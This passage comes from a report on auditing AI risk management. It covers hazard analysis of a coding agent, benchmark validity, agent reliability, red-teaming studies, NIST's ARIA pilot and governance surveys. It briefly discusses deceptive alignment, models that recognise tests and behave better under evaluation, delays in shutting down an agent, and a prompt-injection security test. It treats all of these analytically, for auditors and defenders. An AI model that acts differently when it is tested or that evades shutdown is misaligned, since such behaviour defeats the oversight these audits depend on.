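The equal totals are a coincidence, since the researchers limited some of the analyses to selected steps and did not try to make the lists complete. The differences in content matter more. In the FMEA of the training data, they found that a filter for non-English text might also delete new English words from particular social groups, which could make the product worse for artists from those groups. In the STPA, they found the same problem and several problems between teams. In one, the responsible-AI team gives its filtering requirements to the product team too late to be used, so harmful images would enter the training data even if every filter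 worked perfectly.

Each analysis of one part took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. At that rate, one FMEA and one STPA for each of the lender's 12 high-risk systems would take 240 to 288 hours, or six to seven working weeks for one person. Analyzing all 140 systems this way would take at least 2,800 hours, which is another reason to rank systems by risk first. The lender's staff might need less time, because they would already know much of what the researchers had to find out.

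The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they compared their findings with published literature but not with failures in a working product. The trial therefore shows that outsiders can identify plausible hazards without seeing inside the model, but not how many real hazards they missed.

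### Three methods on one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a harder case, a leading AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write and run code on the company's systems. They built a generic model of such a company from public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do. They did not use FMEA because it deals less well with risks that arise between components.

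The analysis covered three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions, and found eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts the agent down after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but needed an approval that took too long, or the alert may have been waiting in a queue. Testing the agent alone would not reveal either cause.

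They also used two related methods. The first, called STECA, is a check of published plans for missing controllers and missing feedback. It produced about 50 points about completeness and consistency. Four control actions had no named owner in the public documents:

- keeping the access rules up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model
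- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues point out that the companies may well have internal owners for all four. But nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and California law requires some of this work. These four gaps are the study's most practical result for an auditor of Govern, because a company could address each one by naming the person responsible and providing a record of that person's decisions.

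With the other method, FRAM, analysts look at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause a failure. The researchers described four such patterns and discarded two more that proved unrealistic or too ordinary. In one, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code. The researchers argue that this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The lender has the same problem, because its underwriters read the model's reasons for a refusal before forming their own. It could have them write down their own reasons before seeing the model's in one case out of twenty, then compare the two.

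Some of the measurements they recommend would suit MEASURE 2.4 and 3.1: the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. An auditor would need these figures over several months, since a single reading can't reveal a slow decline.

The researchers had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any hazard occurs in practice and refused to rank the hazards. They also expected other analysts to draw a different control structure and find different hazards, which is a serious limit for auditing. A second analyst can use the diagram and written scenarios to see where they disagree with the first, but the study did not include a second analyst.

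The researchers used a language model to write about 250 causal scenarios and a separate instance to group them into 35 types. They checked the output and warned that the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) supports using language models with human checking. The models speed up the writing and suggest failures that people may not have thought of, but a person has to validate the results because the models rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

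The tool can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved validation errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. If the lender used such a tool, its auditor would want the model version, prompts and system description on file with the finished FMEA.

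### Probability bands for failures nobody has seen

The lender could replace its guessed occurrence rating because it had 600 memos to count. Some failures of advanced AI have no such record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example FMEA entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. The entry lists the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". No test set of ordinary tasks would provide a measured rate to replace that estimate.

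*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. Assessors divide a possible disaster into steps, from a capability of the AI system to the harm it causes, and work through them both forwards and backwards. They place likelihood and severity in wide bands, with examples for reference, instead of stating exact probabilities. They must also record the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them.

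These bands have an advantage over FMEA ratings because they refer to real quantities. If the lender estimated that 1% to 10% of its 20,000 refusal drafts a year contain a false reason, that would be 200 to 2,000 drafts. The range is wide, but the multiplication is valid. An auditor could later test the estimate by counting the errors, which is hard to do with a rating of 6.

When assessors disagree, they discuss the reasons for their different estimates and then choose the highest reasonable one. This guards against complacency but hides how far apart the estimates were. An auditor should ask for the estimates from before the discussion, which show whether the result depends on who took part. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, their workbook was an early version in its first user tests, so there was little experience to judge it by.

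The approach still depends on someone thinking of the failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. That assumption fits a reactor with well-understood parts better than a language model in an open-ended setting, where a wrong answer can look like a right one.

### Catalogues of agent failures

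One remedy is to collect failures that have already happened. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 task records from groups of AI agents built with seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that better models alone would not eliminate all of these failures. A team starting an FMEA could use such a catalogue as a checklist, provided that two people would classify the same failure the same way.

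Several later studies measured agreement between labellers with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws its failures from published research and GitHub. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) had two experts label 330 medical cases. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared labels from two AI models on six tasks.

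| Study | What the raters labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Failures, in the first round | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Failure names, later (a person and a language model) | 0.72 and 0.81 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Exact set of failure categories | 0.57 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Type of step where the failure occurred | 0.81 |
| *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* | Nine failure modes, on average | 0.76 |
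| *BenchTrace* | Failure mode (two AI models) | 0.23 to 0.64 |

The studies used different cases and different numbers of categories, so their figures can't be used to rank the catalogues. The comparison within *Repair or Resample?* is more informative. Its three raters agreed well on the type of step where a failure occurred, but less well on the kind of failure. All three chose the same set of categories in only 52% of cases. The category with the lowest agreement, for agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress, had a kappa of 0.37, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it.

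The improvement in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* is harder to interpret. Borderline cases and different readings of the finer categories caused problems in the first round. The higher figures compare a person with a language model, and the researchers treat that comparison only as supporting evidence. They also had a second person label a sample without seeing the earlier labels, which better tests whether the definitions work for people.

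Disagreement of this kind would affect the lender's priorities. One analyst might file 25 of 40 faulty memos under "invented fact" and 15 under "misread document", while another does the reverse. They would agree on the total error rate, but the first would change the model's instructions and the second would buy better software for reading scans. Before relying on the counts, the lender could have both analysts label the same memos separately and rewrite the definitions where their labels differ. If they still disagree, it could merge the two categories for the audit and test both remedies on the 40 memos.

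## Tests of the measuring instruments

An auditor can confirm that the lender's staff ran the test on time, filed the results and stayed under the 3% limit, but if the test measures the wrong thing, applicants will be no better protected. Under MEASURE 2.13, an organisation therefore assesses how well its testing works. Disagreement between labellers is only one possible fault. A test can do well on any of these four properties and badly on another.

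| Property | Meaning | How the lender could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The test measures what its name claims | A fairness test counts how often drafts mention age, which a biased draft may never do |
| Repeatability | A second run gives much the same result | The same model and files produce 2% errors on Monday and 5% on Thursday |
| Scorer agreement | Different scorers give the same answer the same mark | One underwriter accepts "insufficient income" as a reason and another rejects it |
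| Transfer | The result holds in real use | The test files are clean scans, but applicants send photos from their phones |

Researchers often call repeatability "reliability", but NIST uses that word for a system's ability to keep performing as required. The two properties are connected because an erratic system gives erratic results unless the tester runs it many times.

### What benchmarks measure

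In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,189. A language model cut the set to 522, and 29 expert reviewers removed another 77 by hand. The reviewers then recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

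About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured its intended subject, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two models' scores is due to chance.

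The choice of questions can also undermine a benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it would solve problems with harder numbers.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid even if its article doesn't argue that it is. The review also left out tests that companies publish outside the conferences. The reviewers' coding was only moderately consistent, with an average kappa of 0.52 when two of them coded the same 46 papers. Another team could get noticeably different percentages, although the 16% probably wouldn't become a majority.

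In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models in a similar order. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended on the answer format.

They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

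ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the lender ranks five language models on two bias tests. The two rankings are the same except that first and second place are swapped, as are fourth and fifth. Four models therefore differ by one rank, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

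Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks on the same subject often did not. Many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative for benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its model ranked near the top on one bias benchmark even if it would rank near the bottom on another.

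BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may partly measure reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. If the lender's supplier improves its model's reasoning, the model's BBQ accuracy may rise without any change in how it treats people.

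A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad, because a model could be fair about gender and unfair about age. But gender and race rankings from the same benchmark were more alike than gender rankings from different benchmarks, which suggests that a benchmark's design affects the result as much as the kind of bias it tests. The method can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, matched its own label far better than any capability label.

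The lender has only one memo system, so it can't calculate correlations across 53 models, but it could check whether the loan types with the most errors in its test also produce the most upheld complaints. If they don't, either the test or the complaints process is missing something.

### Repeated runs and faulty answer keys

In a March 2026 comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University warned evaluators not to present a single run as proof that a model can do a task reliably. The latest version of the study behind that comment, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the supplier allowed it, but factors such as server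 load could still change the outcome.

They scored consistency by taking p, the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, and averaging this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because its five runs would sometimes have the same outcome by chance. The score therefore has to be read alongside accuracy and compared with this chance average of 0.2 rather than with zero.

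The consistency score is less useful when errors are rare. In the lender's test, which ran 600 files five times, consistency is 1.00 if the same 12 files failed every time and 0.94 if 60 different files failed once each. Because these scores are so close, the lender's auditor should ask for the outcome of every file as well as the average.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and small models often matched or beat larger ones. Most agents still performed well when a tool failed, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The models' stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but on the general tasks, recent models' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A lender therefore couldn't safely use such a model's confidence to decide which memos to check. Rabanser and colleagues tried only one software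 setup per benchmark, and another might produce different results.

A test can also produce the same error on every run if its answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those 26, the agents were more accurate, and almost all seemed better at judging their own work. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. If the lender's two senior underwriters had recorded the wrong reason in six of the files that the system "failed", the true count would be six errors instead of 12, and repeat runs would not reveal this.

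Small differences in procedure also affect results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an established benchmark project, on the models and benchmarks they shared. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. It was 0.25 on four where the model's free-form answer had to match the key exactly, probably because HELM gave the models worked examples first. These averages are rough because only three models overlapped, and a rank correlation between three models without ties can take only four values.

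Red-teaming results are especially hard to repeat. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that an attack success rate describes only one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They suggest using the average of several sessions as a benchmark. If the lender's testers broke the memo system in 8% of attempts and an auditor manages 15%, both figures could be correct. The auditor needs the original attacks, the model version and the settings to find out why the rates differ.

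### AI models as scorers

Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17% used a language model to score at least some answers. Rabanser and colleagues also used one for their safety results and listed this as a limitation.

Desai and colleagues tested whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they share a subject or because they share a scoring format. When they sorted benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, exact match and AI judge), both mattered, but format had about twice the effect of subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they sorted benchmarks only into AI-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer made rankings more alike.

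One explanation is that AI judges reward qualities the test isn't meant to measure, such as a certain style. Another is that the benchmarks they grade call for longer written answers, which some models are better at. The study can't fully separate the two. In either case, if the lender has one AI model grade its tests of accuracy, bias and privacy, three good results are weaker evidence than they look. Human graders should regrade a sample from each test without seeing the AI's marks.

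### Human auditors with AI help

AI can also influence people who are supposed to make the final judgment. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half had the AI help first. Most had never done red-teaming. The AI tools suggested attacks, flagged possible failures at the end of a conversation and drafted a report. The students could change or reject anything the tools produced.

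| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated High or Critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median report length | 16 words | 52 words |

The tool's help made the students better at finding failures, although 35 of the 71 had no successful attack with or without it. Its effect on their judgment is more worrying. The tool flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and in 96% of those the students recorded the same type of failure as the tool. They submitted 150 of the 160 reports it drafted unchanged.

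Those flags don't seem to have deserved so much trust. Only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the tool's 275 flags were false alarms, unless its definition of "failure" was much broader. Some students complained that the tool reported too much. One said they spent little time thinking about the reports when the AI helped.

The students chose their own conversations, so the study didn't measure whether two auditors would agree about the same one. But it shows how agreement could become meaningless. Suppose two auditors use the same tool on the same evidence, and each independently keeps the tool's category 96% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will agree at least 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). Their kappa could also be high, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for both auditors copying the tool. The audit would then meet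 the fourth condition for auditability, that a second auditor would reach the same finding, even if neither auditor had made a judgment.

An audit firm could prevent this by having auditors record their own finding before the tool shows its answer, and by giving the second auditor a different tool or none. Running the auditing tools on a different model from the assistant's would also help. In the study, both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have had the same blind spots.

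Professional auditors with more time might edit more than students in a classroom. In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI for online shopping companies. Before acting on a finding, the evaluators wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted to test the auditing tools, which would need checking and updating like any other AI system.

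### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) addresses transfer by testing the same application in several ways. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet or plan trips without inventing facts. These harmless tasks stood in for serious ones, so a spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

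NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three kinds of testing: model testing, with scripted prompts, to confirm what an application could do; red teaming, to put it under stress; and field testing, to show how people engaged with it in ordinary use. Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations, according to NIST (2025).

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes scores for three applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application isn't valid or reliable. An application's overall score is the highest of its other three scores.

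| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Readers can't use the rows to rank the applications, because each application did a different task and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. Comparisons within each row are more useful. The travel planner and the television guide did better in the scripted test than with people. The meal planner did much worse in the scripted test than with field testers.

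Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The third is plausible because all eight prompts concerned the same Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs. The overall score is the maximum across the three kinds of testing. That is a cautious choice, but it meant that the smallest test, with these eight prompts, alone determined the result. An average of the three would have been 4.16.

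Users and annotators also disagreed about the television guide. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gave a risk score of 0, while annotators scored its rule violations in field testing at 3.26. The two groups were answering slightly different questions, because annotators also counted withholding information that the user was allowed to have as a violation. Users can't easily notice what an application has left out, just as the lender's applicants can't easily notice when a memo omits their second job.

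NIST's *ARIA Annotation* presents the labelling as a way to account for assessors' subjectivity. NIST reports two sets of judgments on whether an application broke its rules. Of the definite answers, 29% were "yes" in the non-calibrated set and 18% in the calibrated set. Calibration usually means training annotators to apply a question in the same way, but it may not explain the difference, because the two sets may cover different conversations. These totals also can't show how often two annotators agreed about the same conversation.

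NIST concluded that the pilot had shown how to combine the three kinds of testing with expert labels and users' opinions, and that this approach held "great promise" for future evaluations. It drew no conclusion about whether the applications were safe, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme. NIST is still working on uncertainty estimates. It matched the questions to the property it wanted to measure only after testing, and plans to do this during design next time.

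### Models that recognise a test

A model's results may also fail to transfer because the test questions were in its training data. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. The original GSM8K questions, or ones like them, had probably been in the models' training data.

A model can also recognise a test that it has never seen. Tests often use stock names and unusually tidy documents, and AI developers have reported finding remarks in models' written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. This matters even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because training may have made it more careful in situations that look like tests.

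Suppose the memo system gives a wrong reason in 1% of drafts when a file looks like a test and in 4% otherwise. If half the test files look artificial, the lender will measure a rate of 2.5%, below its 3% limit, and pass the system, although the rate in real use is 4%. A second run would give about the same figure, and the scorers might agree on every draft.

The lender's 600 refused applications are real, so they are hard for the model to recognise as a test. Its security test, in which staff hide an instruction in an invented applicant's documents, is easier to recognise. To check whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, the lender could run the same files through the test setup and a copy of the live system, then compare the results. If the results differ, something about the setup is changing the model's behaviour, though the cause may be a technical setting rather than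 recognition of the test. If they match, the model may have recognised the files in both places, so the lender should still check live memos.

### Whether such tests can support a pass or a fail

NIST called AI measurement "generally immature" in 2024, and much of the later evidence supports that view. Critics of pass-or-fail audits can argue that a pass mark hides these doubts about measurement. Pass marks also encourage suppliers to try several tests and publish only a favorable result. A model with a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent bias tests has an 89% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

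People can compare and correct imperfect tests as long as someone has documented them. Researchers could find the 24 faulty airline tasks because the benchmark was public. Readers of an early draft by Rabanser and colleagues spotted a mistake in the stated consistency calculation, and the researchers thanked them in the final version. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers, so anyone who doubts the finding about BBQ can redo the analysis. While a company waits for a perfect test, outsiders have nothing to check.

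Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency and safety that an AI agent must reach before a company moves it from a trial into full use. The minimum would be higher for an agent that acts alone than for one whose work a person reviews. They also warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and say that a good score should be necessary for deployment but never sufficient.

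Whether a pass or fail makes sense depends on the claim. "No more than 3% of refusal drafts give a wrong main reason" is narrow enough for one, because the lender can test it on real files, with a written scoring rule and two people scoring separately, and an auditor can repeat the work. "The model is unbiased" is too broad, because different bias benchmarks don't agree with one another. For that claim, an auditor could reasonably report which tests the lender ran, how it chose them and the results, and fail the lender only if it had hidden a bad result or kept no record.

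These tests don't help if they are kept secret. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of ARIA, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems. The government had reportedly not published the results, so other testers could not repeat the attacks or dispute the count.

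## Surveys, interviews and a simulation of adoption

A company's risk management is mostly out of public view. Researchers have sent organisations questionnaires, read their annual reports and collected practitioners' complaints to find out whether they do the work that the AI RMF describes. Two researchers also used a language model to simulate the staff of a lender.

### What health insurers told regulators

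One of the more reliable surveys covers US health insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, has its own AI principles, and 16 states wanted to know what insurers were doing about them. The states sent out questions in October 2024 under their legal powers to examine insurers. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the larger insurers in those states had to respond, and 93 companies took part.

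Making the survey mandatory helps because companies with poor governance can't ignore it. The states also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether an insurer had complied with the law. That gave insurers less reason to hide a "no", although a careless "yes" also carried little risk.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that nearly 92% of insurers said they had AI governance principles modelled on the NAIC's. Fewer reported the testing and records that would put such principles into practice.

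| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you test outcomes for bias? | 63 | 21 |
| Do you test for model drift? | 63 | 25 |
| Do you audit your AI models? | 59 | 25 |
| Do you document model validation? | 64 | 20 |
| Do you document unfair discrimination? | 53 | 31 |

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The answers on drift add up to 88 and each of the other rows adds up to 84, so either four more insurers answered that question or one of the numbers is wrong.

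The 59 insurers that audit their models use "audit" to mean different things. They described bias audits, performance audits, compliance audits and independent internal audits. Some of these may be only reviews if they have no stated criterion.

The survey doesn't give a separate figure for use of the AI RMF either. Between 69% and 75% of insurers, depending on the area of business, said they followed some other established standard, but Humphreys counts guidance from NIST, the White House and others together.

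The insurers' written answers give a better idea of what they mean by "yes". Asked how it oversees suppliers, one insurer wrote that it had aligned its governance with NIST's framework and the NAIC's principles, and that it put AI requirements into its contracts. Another wrote, "We are in the midst of defining this." A third monitors how quickly staff make decisions, to detect whether they rely too much on AI.

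Some questions were also hard to answer. Only 24 insurers said that applicants could contest an adverse underwriting decision. US law bars insurers from refusing most applicants for these plans on health grounds, so some insurers may have said no because they make no such decisions. One company objected to a question about how far AI automates its decisions, and asked whether this included "Spelling algorithms for Outlook".

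### Surveys of volunteers

Most other surveys rely on volunteers, and many have a sponsor with something to sell. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) had 351 respondents, recruited through newsletters, business partners and online advertising. The AI governance company Pacific AI sponsored the survey, and its own newsletter was one of the recruiting channels. Schellman (2026), which certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, commissioned a survey of 525 professionals at US companies with at least 500 employees.

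The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, is based on responses from more than 670 people in 45 countries. The responses were collected in spring 2024, so the results are already old. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals.

| Practice | Share reporting it | Survey |
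|---|---|---|
| A policy on AI use | 75% | Gradient Flow |
| A role or office for AI governance | 59% | Gradient Flow |
| An AI governance committee | 39% | *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* |
| Risk evaluation of AI projects | 45% | Gradient Flow |
| Monitoring of AI systems in use | 48% | Gradient Flow |
| Incident procedures specific to AI | 44% | Schellman |
| A documented, regularly tested way to shut down or override AI | 12% | ISACA |

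Policies are more common than monitoring, and tested shutdown procedures are rare. But the surveys asked different people different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

In the Gradient Flow survey, 30% of respondents reported that their development teams had received education on the AI RMF. Among small companies, the figure for most major standards, including the AI RMF, was about 14%. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, found that many of its respondents were familiar with the framework. None of these findings measures use of the AI RMF, since a team can know the framework well without using it.

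Relying on volunteers can distort a survey's results even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies monitor their AI systems. If 40% of those companies answer a survey, but only 15% of the other 700 do, the surveyor hears from 120 companies that monitor their systems and 105 that don't. The published figure would be 53%, although the true one is 30%. Gradient Flow can't calculate a response rate to check for this, because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements.

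Survey answers also depend on the form of the question. When Gradient Flow asked whether organisations gave employees annual training in the safe development and use of AI, 65% said yes. In answers about specific governance practices, only 22% reported regular AI literacy training. The two kinds of training may differ a little, but probably not enough to explain the 43-point gap. Gradient Flow acknowledges that its yes-or-no questions don't measure the quality or funding of the training. It also gives two different figures, 9% and 29%, for the share of small companies that monitor AI systems in use.

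Offering more than two answers doesn't always solve the problem. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) asked organisations to choose the description that best fitted their AI strategy. One option combined a fully working strategy, responsible data practices, centrally managed tools and a basic plan for procurement and talent. A company with only three of these four couldn't answer accurately.

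### How a sponsor can colour a result

In Schellman's survey, 74% of enterprises said they were ready for an AI audit, and 27% of respondents called their own governance programme fully mature. Schellman's headline treated the second figure as the share that are ready ("Only 27% Actually Are"), but both figures are self-ratings that nobody checked with an audit. A company can also pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

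The other answers support Schellman's suspicion better than the headline does. Only 57% of respondents said their company had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% (74 − 57) must have thought their company could pass an audit without one. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% thought it could pass without incident procedures for AI. They may be right if the audit doesn't cover these things, but Schellman sells audits that do, so it has an interest in companies worrying about lacking them.

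ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) also promotes the courses and credentials that ISACA sells in AI audit, security and risk. Its most striking result is that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. This measures what respondents know, and at the lender an internal auditor might not know the answer even though the engineer on call does. It would still be worrying if the engineer didn't know. A timed drill would be a better way than another poll to find out how quickly the lender could halt a system.

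A survey's choice of adjective can also change its results considerably. In Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), run with the vendor konaAI, about 25% of 193 compliance leaders reported a "strong" governance framework. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*, more than two-fifths of organisations in another survey had no "formal" AI risk framework, so more than half may have had one. The surveys had different samples, but they also measured different qualities, since a formal framework can be weak.

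### What companies disclose

Unlike survey data, data from annual reports don't depend on who chooses to respond. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025. Of the 1,561 reports for 2025, 918 still did not mention AI risk.

However, *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of risk disclosures by the world's largest companies, points out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage. It may also disclose a risk without doing anything serious about it. For example, the lender's annual report could discuss the risk of false reasons for refusal while its underwriters sign memos they haven't read.

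### Practitioners' complaints and the replies

In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 61% of respondents said that a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on their AI governance work, and 39% said their organisation did not clearly define or follow up on its expectations for AI. These answers are consistent with the AI RMF, which leaves metrics and limits to the user, but the respondents were describing AI governance in general.

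Only 18% of respondents in the same survey thought their governance budget was sufficient, while 64% did not. Gradient Flow found that 36% of small companies had a role or office for AI governance, compared with 64% of medium-sized companies and 62% of large ones. Ya Xu, then head of data and AI at LinkedIn, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* that good risk management needs resources and expertise that not all companies can afford.

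Of the complaints, a lack of authority is the hardest to address with a better document. In the IAPP and Credo AI survey, 44% of respondents reported that AI governance had no clear mandate and 35% that it lacked representation at senior levels, but only 10% cited a lack of board support. A board can approve of AI governance in general without giving anyone the power to delay a launch. The main obstacle in Gradient Flow's survey was pressure to reach the market quickly, cited by 45% of all respondents and 56% of technical leaders.

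Companies also have to satisfy several frameworks at once. One health insurer reviews its suppliers' AI against the criteria it uses for its own AI. It told regulators that it would simplify these reviews if there were widely accepted outside certifications like HITRUST, a security certification common in US health care. Some companies avoid part of the duplication by adding AI questions to their existing privacy assessments.

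These are survey answers and expert comments, so nobody could ask a respondent what "no clear mandate" meant at their company. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in more depth and also found people who couldn't say who was responsible for a dataset, but those interviews were about hazard analysis, not the AI RMF.

Defenders of the framework value its structure. Endashaw (2025), in *On the Frontlines*, presents it to fellow internal auditors as an answer to AI risks. The insurer that aligned itself with NIST uses the same controls for suppliers' systems as for its own, so it does not need a new standard for each contract. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Mastercard makes a similar case for formal processes in general. A small team screens AI projects across the company, spends most of its effort on the riskier ones and sends anything potentially high-risk to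 a council of senior leaders. Mastercard credits these streamlined processes with letting the team cover a lot of ground, but it was describing its own work and gave no count of failures prevented.

### A simulated lender

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked for where an organisation's use of the AI RMF breaks down. They start from a gap between awareness and adoption, citing Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies. That study's title refers only to "RMF", which is also NIST's abbreviation for an older information security framework, so the citation alone doesn't establish that the gap concerns AI.

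In the simulation, a language model, GPT-5.5, played four people at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner. Each dealt with two AI systems. One was a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan risk. The other was an underwriting copilot, a language model that helps underwriters, much like the memo system.

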